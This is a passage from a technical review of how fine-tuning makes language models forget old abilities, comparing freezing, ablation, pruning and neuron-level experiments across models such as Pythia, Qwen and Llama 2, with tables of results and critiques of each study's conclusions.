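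| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0 / +0.1 | 2.9 / −0.4 | 57.0 / −13.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3 / +1.6 | 4.4 / −0.4 | 36.9 / −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 51.0 / +4.4 | 12.3 / −9.4 | 26.8 / −36.3 |

Freezing the lowest band of the output embeddings removed 31–51% of the forgetting and did not reduce learning. In Pythia-1.4B, this band held less than 6% of the model's weights. Freezing the same number of body weights, again those with the smallest gradients, removed at most 12.3% of the forgetting. Freezing the lowest band of the input embeddings had almost no effect.

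Han and colleagues conclude that forgetting and learning happen in different parts of the network, but the table supports only the weaker claim that freezing the output embeddings reduces forgetting without reducing learning. In four of the five models, freezing the body band most important for learning prevented more forgetting than freezing the output band did. That body band holds far more weights, and a model that learns less Korean can be expected to forget less English. The output embeddings are also not unique in OLMo, where freezing the body weights with the largest gradients prevented 25.5% of the forgetting and reduced learning by only 1.0%, although that band has roughly half as many weights as the output band.

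The number of frozen weights also matters for protecting old abilities within the output embeddings. In a Qwen run whose training text included 1% old data, freezing a random 96.6% of the rows removed 66.4% of the forgetting. Freezing the same share but choosing the tokens that were rarest in the new text removed 68.2%, hardly more. However, the random choice reduced learning by 4.4%, while the choice by rarity reduced it by only 0.2%, because it left the rows for more common tokens free to change.

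Like other effects of freezing, causal shares are not additive. The shares of the nine bands total 123% in TinyLlama and 70% in Pythia-410M. Freezing a large part of the body also changes what happens in the output embeddings, so the same forgetting can count towards both shares. In Pythia-410M, freezing the middle band of the body increased forgetting by 28.8%.

### Why the vectors of unused tokens move

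Let h be the final vector, which the model multiplies by each token's output row. If the model gives token t the probability p, the gradient for its row is

(p − 1) · h if t is the correct next token,

p · h if it is not.

In Korean text, an English word such as "river" is almost never the correct next token. Its row therefore receives only the second kind of gradient, which pushes it away from h and lowers its score at every step. The probability p is tiny, so plain gradient descent would hardly move the row.

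Adam moves it much further, because it divides each weight's average gradient m by a running measure of that gradient's size, √v:

step = −η · m / (√v + ε).

The constant ε prevents division by zero and is normally 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient is always g, the size of its step is η · |g| / (|g| + ε), which is close to η even for very small gradients. A gradient of 2 × 10⁻⁵, typical of the body, gives 99.95% of a full step η. A gradient 400 times smaller, 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is typical of the output embeddings, still gives 83%. Steps from a constant gradient also add up, whereas steps from gradients that change sign largely cancel out.

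Input embeddings are mostly unaffected by this drift because a row changes only when its token occurs in the text. In the five models with separate input and output embeddings, every output weight received a gradient, but between 35% and 51% of the input weights never did.

Han and colleagues tested the explanation by raising ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone, so that the typical output weight above takes only 0.05% of a full step. The change removed 39–68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, without a clear loss of learning. Freezing the rows of rare tokens worked about as well, and so did cutting the embeddings' learning rate to a tenth in Qwen, so the benefit comes from stopping the drift rather than from any particular method.

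If this explanation is right, new text should cause more forgetting when it lacks more of the tokens used in the old text. For Pythia-410M, 34% of the tokens in the old test text were rare in the mathematics data, 56% were rare in the code and 63% were rare in the Korean. Forgetting was 0.043 after training on mathematics, 0.080 after code and 0.657 after Korean. The Korean run used a higher learning rate, which roughly quadrupled its forgetting, but even a quarter of 0.657 is more than the forgetting in the code run. The same ranking held in two other models. The prediction held less well across different models, where the rank correlation was 0.60, below the target of 0.7 that the team had set in advance.

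### A failed run and the open question about attention

The smallest model, Pythia-160M, is an exception because its training collapsed at the learning rate that gave the most learning. Its loss on old text rose by about 3.1, so the probability it gave the correct token fell on average to roughly a twentieth of its earlier value. Freezing the lowest output band at that rate made forgetting 6.2% worse. At a learning rate thirty times lower, the same freeze removed 68.8% of the forgetting, so the exception comes from the learning rate rather than the model's size.

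The type of training data also changes the result. Han and colleagues fine-tuned models on instructions in English (Alpaca) and in Korean (KoAlpaca), this time freezing whole modules. The table again shows the percentage of forgetting removed and the change in learning. The last column shows the results when they raised ε for the output embeddings instead of freezing anything.

| Model and instructions | Attention frozen | Feed-forward layers frozen | Output embeddings frozen | Rare output rows slowed |
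|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, English | 16.0 / −1.0 | 27.9 / −5.8 | 2.7 / −1.2 | 14.6 / −0.1 |
| Pythia-410M, Korean | 42.7 / −0.7 | 8.2 / −23.1 | −3.7 / +3.0 | 29.8 / +6.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B, English | 7.0 / −0.5 | 39.7 / −3.7 | 0.3 / +0.1 | 5.6 / −0.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B, Korean | 30.2 / +0.4 | 47.8 / −16.3 | −1.6 / +0.5 | 33.1 / +0.9 |

With English instructions, which contain little new vocabulary, most of the forgetting depends on changes in the body. With Korean instructions, freezing attention removed 30–43% of the forgetting with almost no reduction in learning. This worked as well as slowing updates to the output embeddings, and it doesn't fit the idea that the body can retain old abilities only by learning less. However, attention contains many weights, and Han and colleagues ran no matched control for freezing it. Freezing it may also have indirectly reduced the drift in the output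 embeddings. They leave open whether attention makes a separate contribution.

Freezing the entire output table did not reduce forgetting during training on Korean instructions, although slowing updates to the rows of rare tokens removed about 30% of it. Han and colleagues suggest that changes to the rows of common tokens normally protect the old abilities, and that a full freeze prevents these changes too. This explanation is still a guess, because their evidence for protective changes comes from the rows of absent tokens. It also has to explain why freezing the whole table removed 47% of the forgetting in TinyLlama during training on Korean text.

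### Preventing damage and repairing it

If changes to the output rows cause a large share of the loss in English, the rows may store the lost ability, or changing them may only damage an ability that depends on many parts of the network. If the loss were confined to the rows, restoring their original values after training should bring the ability back.

The rows of absent tokens had moved largely in one shared direction, which accounted for 66–81% of their squared movement. When Han and colleagues removed part of this shared movement after training, they recovered at most 4.6% of the forgetting in any of three models. Removing all of it reduced what the models had learned by between 7.7% and 133.6%. Keeping the shared movement and removing the rest increased forgetting by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4, so the other changes had evidently been helping the model keep its old abilities while the rows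 drifted. In another Qwen run, resetting the rows completely made forgetting worse at every point tested, by 12% early in training and 69% at the end.

The two results are consistent if the network adapts to the drifting rows as it trains. Freezing a row prevents its drift and also changes the gradients that reach the layers below. A row restored after training is used with layers that have adapted to its drifted version. Gheini and colleagues had a similar problem when they put English embeddings back into a translation model whose body had since learned to produce Spanish. A causal share therefore identifies changes that lead to forgetting, but does not show where the model stored the ability or where the damage ended up.

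Restoring weights works much better when done across most of the network at once. Han and colleagues moved every weight of a Qwen model halfway back to its old value, which reversed 81% of the forgetting but also 29.9% of the learning. Moving the weights a tenth of the way back reversed 22% of the forgetting. However, reverting just a range of Gemma's layers restored much of its reading comprehension, so partial restoration can work in some models.

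In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired models with much less loss of accuracy on the new task. They fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on seven English tasks and tested them on nine other benchmarks. They then used singular value decomposition to split the change in each weight matrix into simple patterns of different strengths, and kept only the strong ones (for a square matrix, those more than 2.858 times as strong as the median). Where fine-tuning had lowered a benchmark score by at least 3 points, this recovered 81% of the loss on average, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the new task. Moving all the weights part of the way back toward their original values recovered 76% and kept about as much accuracy on the new task.

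Abro and Tahir think the weak patterns are mostly noise accumulated during training. The new tasks were also probably easier to preserve than a new language, since these models could already read English and answer questions. Forgetting can therefore be reversible in one setting and almost impossible to reverse with a local edit in another, and a freezing experiment alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

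The failure to repair the rows also raises the question of whether forgetting mainly makes some tokens too unlikely. Yang (2026), in *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, tested this on 14 pairs of models, each an original and a version trained further on instructions or a new subject. Giving each token a fixed bonus or penalty recovered less than 10% of the lost ability to predict ordinary web text. Also adjusting the predictions' overall confidence raised this to at most 36%. The same two corrections recovered 29% in a simulation where Yang damaged a model at random, so even the 36% is weak evidence that further training had merely made some tokens more likely and others less likely.

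Old knowledge can nevertheless survive after a model stops using it in its output. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing sequences that used the omitted rules. But when one of these rules appeared in the input, they still represented it correctly and used it to predict what came next. This ability began to fade only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed the same delay.

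Halving the learning rate doubled the time before the models stopped using the deleted rules, but quadrupled the time before their internal representations deteriorated. A freezing experiment that measures only a model's output can therefore show why the model stops using the rules but miss the deterioration in its representations.

### When less forgetting only means less learning

Freezing can appear to protect old knowledge only because it stops the model from learning anything that would interfere. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues showed this with factual questions in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it could not. Then they tested it on other questions it had been able to answer before training, and counted new mistakes as hallucinations. The table gives accuracy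 in percent. The feed-forward layers have two matrices, "gate" and "up", that process the input and a third, "down", that produces the output.

| Part trained | New facts | Old facts not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward, "down" only | 8.6 | 91.8 |
| Feed-forward, "gate" and "up" only | 24.2 | 88.3 |
| All feed-forward layers | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| Everything | 94.6 | 78.0 |
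| Everything, on known questions only | – | 95.8 |

Forgetting rose with the number of new facts learned, whichever part was trainable. Training only attention preserved the old facts well because the model learned almost none of the new ones. Storing old facts in the feed-forward layers and protecting them by freezing those layers can't explain the difference in the last column, since training every layer did even less harm when the data contained no new facts (last row).

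Learning fewer new facts didn't always preserve more old ones. Training only the query matrices of attention taught the model fewer new facts than training only the "down" matrices, but it also left accuracy on old facts lower, at 90.1% compared with 91.8%. In a discussion of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues write that training all of attention does not give enough protection and that only training a single attention matrix does. That conflicts with the results in the table. They give just one learning rate for these runs, so the model might learn more facts from training attention with other settings.

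Learning new facts does not have to cause this much forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model the countries of invented places, some with names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others with random codes. With a million invented places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points for the name-like versions and by at most 4 for the codes, although the model learned all the new facts in both cases. Their explanation is that the model stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways. To a first approximation, learning a new fact changes the score of an answer to an old question by

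learning rate × effect on that answer × overlap between the two names.

"Bergadena" overlaps strongly with "Milan", so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes Greece a more likely answer for Milan. A random code hardly overlaps with "Milan". Another method, which penalises changes in the model's output probabilities, reduced forgetting from about 15 points to 2 while the model learned nearly as many new facts. Freezing the feed-forward layers is thus an indirect way to prevent this interference, and it also prevents most of the learning.

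The total number of frozen weights can also affect forgetting. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained the language model BERT on four English tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with low-rank adapters. Models with 86.5% or 93.0% of their parameters frozen still forgot about as much as the fully trained one, and forgetting fell sharply only above about 95%. But final average accuracy across the four tasks was 59.5% with adapters and 64.5% with full fine-tuning, so the models with adapters retained earlier tasks better but had learned them less well.

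Choosing individual weights may allow a better compromise than freezing whole components. For a small step of plain gradient descent on new data, the change in the old loss is approximately

−η · Σ (gradient of the old loss × gradient of the new loss),

with one term for each weight. If the two gradients have opposite signs, the step that helps the new task harms the old one. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) finds such a conflict in 50–75% of the weights. Freezing those weights and training the others left almost no forgetting, and the models learned 20–48% more questions than with seven other methods. A harmful update can evidently occur in most of a network's weights, which makes it less likely that one component holds everything that training could damage.

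### Damage that arrives through the inputs

Frozen weights can stop working properly if training changes their inputs, as happened to the second layer of the two-weight network. Aguilar tested this input drift directly by training VGG-8, a small convolutional network, on 20 classes of photographs, then teaching it to recognise the digits in house numbers while 70% of its units stayed frozen. In some runs, Aguilar also cut the connections from trainable units into the frozen units but kept those in the other direction, which let the new task still use the old features.

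With the connections cut, a core made of the units that contributed most to the next layer kept 57.3% accuracy on the old photographs. When the same core was frozen but the connections were left in place, accuracy was 5.6%, hardly better than guessing. Accuracy on the digits was about 81% in both cases. Training did not change the core's weights, so changes in its inputs must have caused most of the loss.

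Cutting the connections to a random core of the same size preserved only 8.7%, because the random units, unlike the selected ones, could not support the old task on their own. Freezing was not always the best protection, since training the whole network at a twentieth of the learning rate preserved 32.6%, compared with 18.5% for an isolated core containing 40% of the units.

The shared residual stream makes it hard to isolate frozen units from changes elsewhere in a transformer. Aguilar froze a group of feed-forward units in Qwen3-1.7B and measured how their inputs changed. Attention accounted for about 49% of the change and the trainable feed-forward units for 27%. The other 24% came from frozen units in earlier layers, whose outputs changed because their own inputs had changed. Freezing attention as well reduced the loss of old abilities by 57%.

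Aguilar then tried to choose the feed-forward weights whose movement would disturb the network most. Changing the weight that connects input j to output i by a small amount δ changes that output by δ · xⱼ, where xⱼ is the input's value. Each weight's score is therefore

(average of xⱼ²) × (influence of output i on what the layer passes on)².

Aguilar froze attention and the 35.2% of feed-forward weights with the highest scores. Qwen learned 150 invented facts, and its old-task score was the lowest of its accuracies on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The vision transformer DINOv3 learned to recognise three-dimensional objects from sets of points, and its old task was classifying photographs. The table gives accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

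| Parts frozen | Qwen, old | Qwen, new | DINOv3, old | DINOv3, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.577 | – | 0.728 | – |
| None | 0.263 | 0.988 | 0.025 | 0.871 |
| Attention | 0.356 | 0.990 | 0.097 | 0.887 |
| Attention and random feed-forward weights | 0.426 | 0.994 | 0.187 | 0.888 |
| Attention and selected feed-forward weights | 0.502 | 0.990 | 0.440 | 0.882 |

In Aguilar's experiment, unlike those of Kaplan and colleagues, freezing reduced forgetting without reducing learning. Qwen learned nearly all 150 facts in every condition, so less learning can't explain the better retention. The studies also differ in that Kaplan and colleagues tested old facts of the same kind as the new ones, while Aguilar tested more general abilities and trained on far fewer facts.

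The selected weights may not be where Qwen stores those abilities. Aguilar calculated the scores from 12 short English texts, but replacing every token with a random one gave a selection that worked about as well (0.503 against 0.500 in a matched experiment). The method seems to find weights that would disturb almost any computation if changed, rather than weights that hold knowledge of a particular language or subject.

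The DINOv3 runs used ten times the usual learning rate and three times the usual training length. At only three times the usual rate, little forgetting remained once attention was frozen, and the selected weights did no better than random ones. Under the harsher settings, the network retained the most when all the original weights were frozen and 10% more feed-forward units were added for the new task. Its accuracy on photographs fell only from 0.728 to 0.725, and it reached 0.868 on the new objects. The new units could still change the inputs to the old ones, so the possibility of input drift does not make serious damage inevitable.

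## How freezing compares with damage, pruning and neuron-level methods

Freezing a component shows whether it has to change during training, but not whether the model uses it, which ablation tests more directly. In pruning, experimenters remove as many weights as they can and check whether the rest are enough to do the task. Results from these methods often seem to conflict about the same weights, usually because the methods measure different things.

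### Damage followed by retraining

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, combined damage with freezing. They fine-tuned Llama 2 separately on six languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and selected the 1% of its weights that had changed least in proportion to their size. Damaging these weights in the 7-billion-parameter model raised its perplexity on Chinese text from about 6.5 to 71,138, while damaging a random 1% raised it only to 6.8. Damaging the least-changed 3% ruined the model in all 30 test languages, including 24 that were not used to choose the weights.

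They then retrained a damaged model on Chinese text, once with the damaged weights frozen at their damaged values and once with those weights free to change. In a control run, they damaged and froze the 1% of weights that had changed most during fine-tuning. The table gives the perplexities.

| Chinese training samples | Chinese, damage frozen | Chinese, damage free to change | English, damage frozen | English, damage free to change | English, control |
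|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73,408 | 73,408 | 31,760 | 31,760 | 15.0 |
| 2,000 | 4,425 | 6.3 | 28,372 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| 10,000 | 226 | 6.0 | 1,979,024 | 15.6 | 15.7 |
| 50,000 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 1,276 | 19.0 | 20.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the damaged 1% of weights holds general linguistic competence. They argue that if those weights are frozen, the model has to relearn the basic rules of language in its other weights, and because it is trained only on Chinese, the new rules suit only Chinese. If the damaged weights can change, they argue, the model rebuilds the general rules there, so its English returns as well.

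The speed of the recovery counts against this reading. The model had regained its English after 2,000 samples of Chinese, which can hardly have taught it any English, so its English vocabulary and grammar must have survived in the other 99% of its weights. (The later rise from 13.9 to 19.0 is ordinary forgetting, since the control run shows it too.) Llama 2 learned from 2 trillion tokens, so whatever 2,000 samples could replace was probably much simpler than the general rules of language. But the surviving weights may have guided the retraining so well that even complicated rules came back quickly. Retraining the damaged weights on sequences without any grammar, such as the paired symbols that Papadimitriou and Jurafsky used, would test this. If English still came back, the damaged weights can't have held grammar.

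The run with frozen damage is easier to explain as compensation. Training adjusted the other 99% of the weights to make up for the damage in Chinese, but the training text provided no signal for doing the same in English.

Several of the same researchers repeated the experiment with longer training. In *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) set the chosen weights to zero and retrained the model on up to 200,000 Chinese samples. After 50,000 samples, English perplexity was 12,455 with those weights frozen at zero and 32 with them free to change. After 200,000, it was 5,302 with them frozen, 449 with them free and 488 in the control run. By then ordinary forgetting had destroyed most of the model's English in every run, so the contrast is clearest early in training.

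### A few critical weights

Damaging 1% of the weights would look just as disastrous if that 1% happened to include a few weights that every computation depends on. Zhao and colleagues found one such weight in the 13-billion-parameter model, the layer norm parameter that scales dimension 2,100 at the start of the second layer. When they reset it to 1, its value before pretraining, perplexity rose from 5.9 to 83,224. Resetting the parameters for two other dimensions in that layer had no effect. A single scaling factor can't hold the grammar of 30 languages, so even total collapse is poor evidence that the damaged weights held linguistic knowledge.

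Other models also have critical weights, which Yu and colleagues (2025) called super weights and found by looking for extreme values inside the network. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set between one and six of these weights to zero in each of five models, which severely damaged all five. In OLMo-1B, zeroing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to 47,951 and lowered accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions from 60.6% to 27.0%. Zeroing a single weight was enough to severely damage Mistral-7B. In five other models, zeroing the two weights with the largest values had no effect, so size alone doesn't identify a critical weight.

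Size may still matter for the 1% regions, because both ways of choosing them probably favour large weights. Optimisers like Adam move most weights by similar amounts, so a large weight changes less in proportion to its size. Zhang and colleagues instead scored each weight θⱼ by how much the loss would change without it,

importance = |L(θ) − L(θ with θⱼ = 0)| ≈ |gⱼ · θⱼ|,

where gⱼ is the gradient for that weight, and added up the scores over training on the six languages. The score is proportional to the weight's size. It is also designed to find weights whose removal does harm, so the harm itself is no surprise. The more informative results are that so few weights are enough and that languages outside the selection suffer as well. A random 1% is a matched control for the number of weights but not for their size.

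Zhang and colleagues tested whether a few critical dimensions could explain the collapse. They removed the most important dimensions from the matrices of the 13-billion-parameter model, either including or excluding dimensions 2100 and 4743, the two known to be critical. Perplexity was about 5.9 before any removal.

| Dimensions removed | Attention, critical ones included | Attention, critical ones spared | Feed-forward, critical ones included | Feed-forward, critical ones spared |
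|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 13.7 | 155 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 313 | 64.0 | 33,996 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 526 | 163 | 32,573 | 8.1 |
| 10 | 5,841 | 2,675 | 524,868 | 45.4 |

In the feed-forward layers, the two critical dimensions account for nearly all the damage until ten dimensions have been removed. In attention they account for much less. When attention dimensions were removed in another way, sparing the critical ones made almost no difference. That comparison is less useful because the rows and columns removed in that test correspond to attention heads, while the critical dimensions are in the residual stream.

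A few critical weights account for much of the collapse. The rest of the region matters too, though the tests don't establish that it matters for language in particular. Damaging the same weights and testing the model on program code or number sequences would help show whether they serve language specifically or computation in general.

### Indispensable weights that need not change

Zhang and colleagues also froze their region at its pretrained values while the model learned. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 Arabic sentences, either in full or with the most important 5% of the weights frozen. At the higher of two learning rates, the perplexities were:

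| Language | All weights trained | Most important 5% frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 3.566 | 3.557 |
| English | 20.6 | 18.8 |
| Chinese | 563 | 90.8 |

The model can't work without these weights, yet it learned Arabic just as well when they were all frozen. The damage and freezing results are compatible because weights can be essential without having to change, as in the second layer of the earlier toy network.

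Freezing the region also seems to have protected Chinese, though not very well. Even with the freeze, the score was more than ten times what it was before training. By the causal share described earlier, the freeze prevented roughly 40% of the forgetting of Chinese. At a learning rate ten times lower, it made hardly any difference.

The experiment did not include a run with a random 5% of the weights frozen, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit came from the choice of weights, since freezing random weights also helped in Aguilar's experiments. Training at an intermediate learning rate might also have preserved more of the model's Chinese without freezing any weights.

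Weights that a model cannot work without can still be poor choices for training. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the largest weights of OLMo-1B, between 100 and 8,192 of them, on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights from the same feed-forward matrices raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, and training low-rank adapters on those matrices raised it to 68.8%.

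They conclude that importance and trainability are different properties. This is surely right, but too high a learning rate is a more ordinary explanation for the collapse than the one they give. The model would have kept its 60.7% if the chosen weights had not moved, so training must have done damage. Every run used the same learning rate, and in one run that also trained the neighbouring weights, the loss climbed from 2 to 202. Their analysis indicates that the loss curves far more steeply along super weights than along ordinary ones. As in the two-weight network, steeper curvature calls for smaller steps, so a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapse. The random-weight run also used only one seed, and most of the 8,192 weights were merely large, since the damage test had confirmed only two critical ones in that model.

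Even so, the harm caused by removing weights is not enough on its own to decide which weights to train. The fact-editing results described earlier, from Hase and colleagues' *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), also support this.

### Freezing and damaging the same neurons in a robot

*Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* applied both methods to the same neurons, which makes the comparison cleaner than in the language models. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, turn on the spot and hop, in a repeating cycle. In each layer of its controller, the researchers looked for groups of neurons that tended to be active together. The largest group changed less from one behaviour to the next than the other neurons did, and the researchers call it the robot's "self".

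They then trained the controller on its next behaviour with either this group or an equal number of other neurons frozen. In further runs, they instead gave one of the two sets new random weights and trained the whole controller. This second design resembles the retraining of Llama 2 in which the damaged weights were free to change.

Freezing the stable group gave the robot higher rewards than freezing other neurons, by a median of 1.6% over 594 pairs of runs. Damaging the stable group gave it lower rewards than damaging other neurons, by a median of 0.6% over 504 pairs. Both results are consistent with a component that the controller uses in every behaviour and seldom has to change. But the effects are small, and when the researchers resampled the pairs, the freezing result was in the same direction in 92.7% of resamples and the damage result in 91.3%. A second analysis, based on ranks,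 gave stronger support, but ranks don't measure the size of the differences, which is small here.

This evidence is far too weak to justify the name "self". The group may represent the robot's body, which matters in all three behaviours, or something else they have in common, such as keeping balance on flat ground. Moving the controller to a different body with the same tasks would help to separate these explanations, because the group should change more than the rest if it represents the body.

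### Damage that hurts one language most

Besides the Llama 2 weights that matter for every language, Zhang and colleagues looked for weights that matter mainly for one. They took the most important 1% of weights for Russian, left out any that were also in the top or bottom 1% for any of the other five languages, and set what remained of the 1% to zero. Russian perplexity rose from 12.1 to 41.4 and Ukrainian from 9.4 to 22.6. Italian rose only from 14.9 to 16.3, and Arabic from 6.8 to 7.1.

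The perplexities are better evidence than an exam in Arabic, where the damage seemed even greater. Removing the weights chosen for Arabic lowered accuracy on the exam from 25.6% to 1.5%, but it also raised the average probability of option A from 0.36 to 0.64, and the team had excluded every question whose correct answer was A. A model that always chose A would have scored zero regardless of its ability in Arabic.

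*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI brain scans as a further test. The scans came from 112 native speakers of English, Chinese or French, who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language for about 100 minutes. The researchers fed the same text to six models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicted activity at each point in the brain from the model's final vectors. Then they damaged the model, fitted the formula again and measured how much worse the predictions became.

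To choose the weights, they trained each model separately on novels in the three languages and scored each weight by multiplying its size by the total size of its gradients. The 1% of weights with the highest combined scores formed the shared core. For each language, they selected another 1% that ranked much higher for that language than for the other two.

Zeroing the shared core lowered the correlation between predicted and real brain activity by 60% on average. Zeroing the weights for one language had a smaller effect, which was strongest in native speakers of that language. Zeroing the English weights also affected predictions for French speakers more than for Chinese speakers, and zeroing the French weights affected predictions for English speakers more than for Chinese speakers. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models, and perhaps the brain, process languages with a shared system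 that includes some specialised parts.

The result for the core is hard to interpret because the damage broke the models. In Qwen2.5-7B it raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, and vectors from a broken model would probably predict brain activity badly whatever the damaged weights had done before. Removing random weights harmed the brain predictions much less, but it also did less damage to the models. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing different kinds of damage that make a model equally bad at predicting text. About 40% of the correlation survived even in models that could no longer handle language. Much of the correlation may therefore come from simple information, such as which words occur during each scan.

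The language-specific result avoids that problem, since those models still worked. But the weights for each language were chosen using only two or three books. The English books were *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, so some of the "English" weights may have been important for nineteenth-century novels rather than for English.

Suppose damage to one group of weights hurts Russian much more than Arabic, and damage to another does the reverse. Neuropsychologists call this a double dissociation and have often taken it as evidence of separate modules in the brain. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, studied a counterexample, a network that learned to pronounce words by way of their meanings and had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. Depending on the damage, either concrete or abstract words could still be the more impaired.

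Two shared units are enough to produce the pattern. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when the evidence for the answer adds up to at least 2. Unit 1 contributes 3 in Russian and 1 in Arabic, and unit 2 contributes 1 in Russian and 3 in Arabic. Without unit 1, the total is 1 in Russian and 3 in Arabic, so the model fails in Russian and succeeds in Arabic. Without unit 2, it fails in Arabic and succeeds in Russian. Each unit contributes to both languages, but counting only right and wrong answers hides the smaller contributions. Perplexity is a more sensitive measure, and its small rises for Italian and Arabic after the Russian damage may reflect the loss of such contributions.

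Zhao and colleagues also proposed a separate region for factual knowledge, but their evidence for it was weaker. It came from two versions of the original Llama that had been trained on a further 30 and 100 billion tokens of Chinese. Their Chinese improved a great deal, but their scores on three exam benchmarks hardly changed. A model can learn a language without learning many new facts even if the same weights hold both, so this comparison doesn't show where either is stored.

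### Subnetworks that are enough for a language

Pruning a weight is equivalent to freezing it at zero, so pruning studies that retrain the remaining weights closely resemble freezing studies. In *Discovering Language-neutral Sub-networks in Multilingual Language Models*, Foroutan, Banaei and colleagues (2022) trained multilingual BERT on a task in one language, removed the 10% of weights with the smallest values, and reset the others to their pretrained values. They repeated this until half the weights were gone, then trained the rest on the same task in another language.

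How well subnetworks transferred between languages depended on the task. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, the subnetworks found with English and French worked for every other language tested. For finding names in a text and predicting hidden words, no subnetwork fully matched one found with the target language itself. Most kept about 98% of its performance at finding names, and perplexity rose by 0.2 to 0.5 when predicting hidden words. So a large part of the model is enough for several languages once it is retrained.

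The team also measured how much the subnetworks overlapped, dividing the number of weights that both kept by the number that either kept. Two subnetworks that each kept a random half of the weights would score 33%, and two for the same language and task, found with different random seeds, scored between 92% and 99%. Subnetworks for different languages scored clearly below that range. The subnetworks for finding names overlapped most across languages but transferred less well than those for judging sentences, so overlap was a poor guide to how well subnetworks transferred between languages.

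The overlap between random halves of the network is a lenient baseline. Every subnetwork started from the same pretrained weights, and the method always removes the smallest weights, so it would remove many of the same ones whatever the language. Pruning the pretrained model by weight size, without further training, would show how much overlap to expect from the shared starting weights and the pruning rule alone.

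When Foroutan and colleagues removed 80% of the weights, transfer between languages became considerably worse. They take this to mean that the heavier pruning removed language-neutral weights. It may also mean that the smaller network had less capacity to compensate, as in Bogoychev's small translation models.

In *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks*, Choenni, Shutova and Garrette (2023) trained XLM-R on examples in five languages. For each language, they then switched off as many attention heads (parallel units within each attention part) as they could while keeping 95% of the model's performance in that language. The heads left on formed the language's subnetwork. For each test question, they estimated which training examples had most influenced the answer. With a language's own subnetwork, the share of helpful examples from that language was mostly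 1 to 8 percentage points higher than with the full model. The model had therefore developed some specialisation, though not much, without anyone imposing it. In one task, all the heads in the German and Russian subnetworks were also in the English one.

Next they forced the subnetworks to specialise by letting examples in each language use and update only that language's subnetwork. Average accuracy with the subnetworks on a paraphrase recognition test rose from 74.8% to 78.4%. But some subnetworks relied less on examples in their own language than before, so the improvement seems to be at least partly due to better sharing between languages.

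Random subnetworks became much more specialised under the same treatment. For the English one, 97% of the most helpful examples were in English. But average accuracy across the languages was only about 56% on a task with two possible answers. Training can evidently make almost any set of heads specific to a language, just as Boglioni and colleagues made randomly chosen weights store facts about particular people. A specialised subnetwork that appears after restricted training is therefore weak evidence of how the model organised its languages before that training.

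### Neurons that respond to one language

The smallest components in this line of research are single neurons in the feed-forward layers. Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced a popular way of finding the language-specific ones, which Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, describe and test. For each language, the experimenter counts how often the neuron's output is positive. Dividing each of these frequencies by their sum gives shares P₁, P₂ and so on, and the neuron's score is their entropy,

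score = −Σ Pₗ · log Pₗ.

A neuron that is active only in French has a score of 0. One that is equally active in all 16 languages that Mondal and colleagues used has a score of log 16, or about 2.8. The neurons with the lowest scores count as language-specific. The score depends on which languages the experimenter includes. For example, a neuron that responds to Hindi and Urdu looks much more specific if Hindi is the only non-European language in the set.

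Mondal and colleagues tried a second method, which ranks neurons by how often their output exceeds a high threshold and needs no comparison between languages. The two methods chose largely different neurons. The team then trained two models to answer questions in English and tested them in other languages with the neurons for the test language set to zero. The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

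| Model and language | No neurons changed | Low-entropy neurons zeroed | High-threshold neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 41 | 32 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 38 | 23 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1, Chinese | 56 | 33 | 55 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 39 | 13 | 39 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 38 | 22 | 33 |
| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 47 | 14 | 48 |

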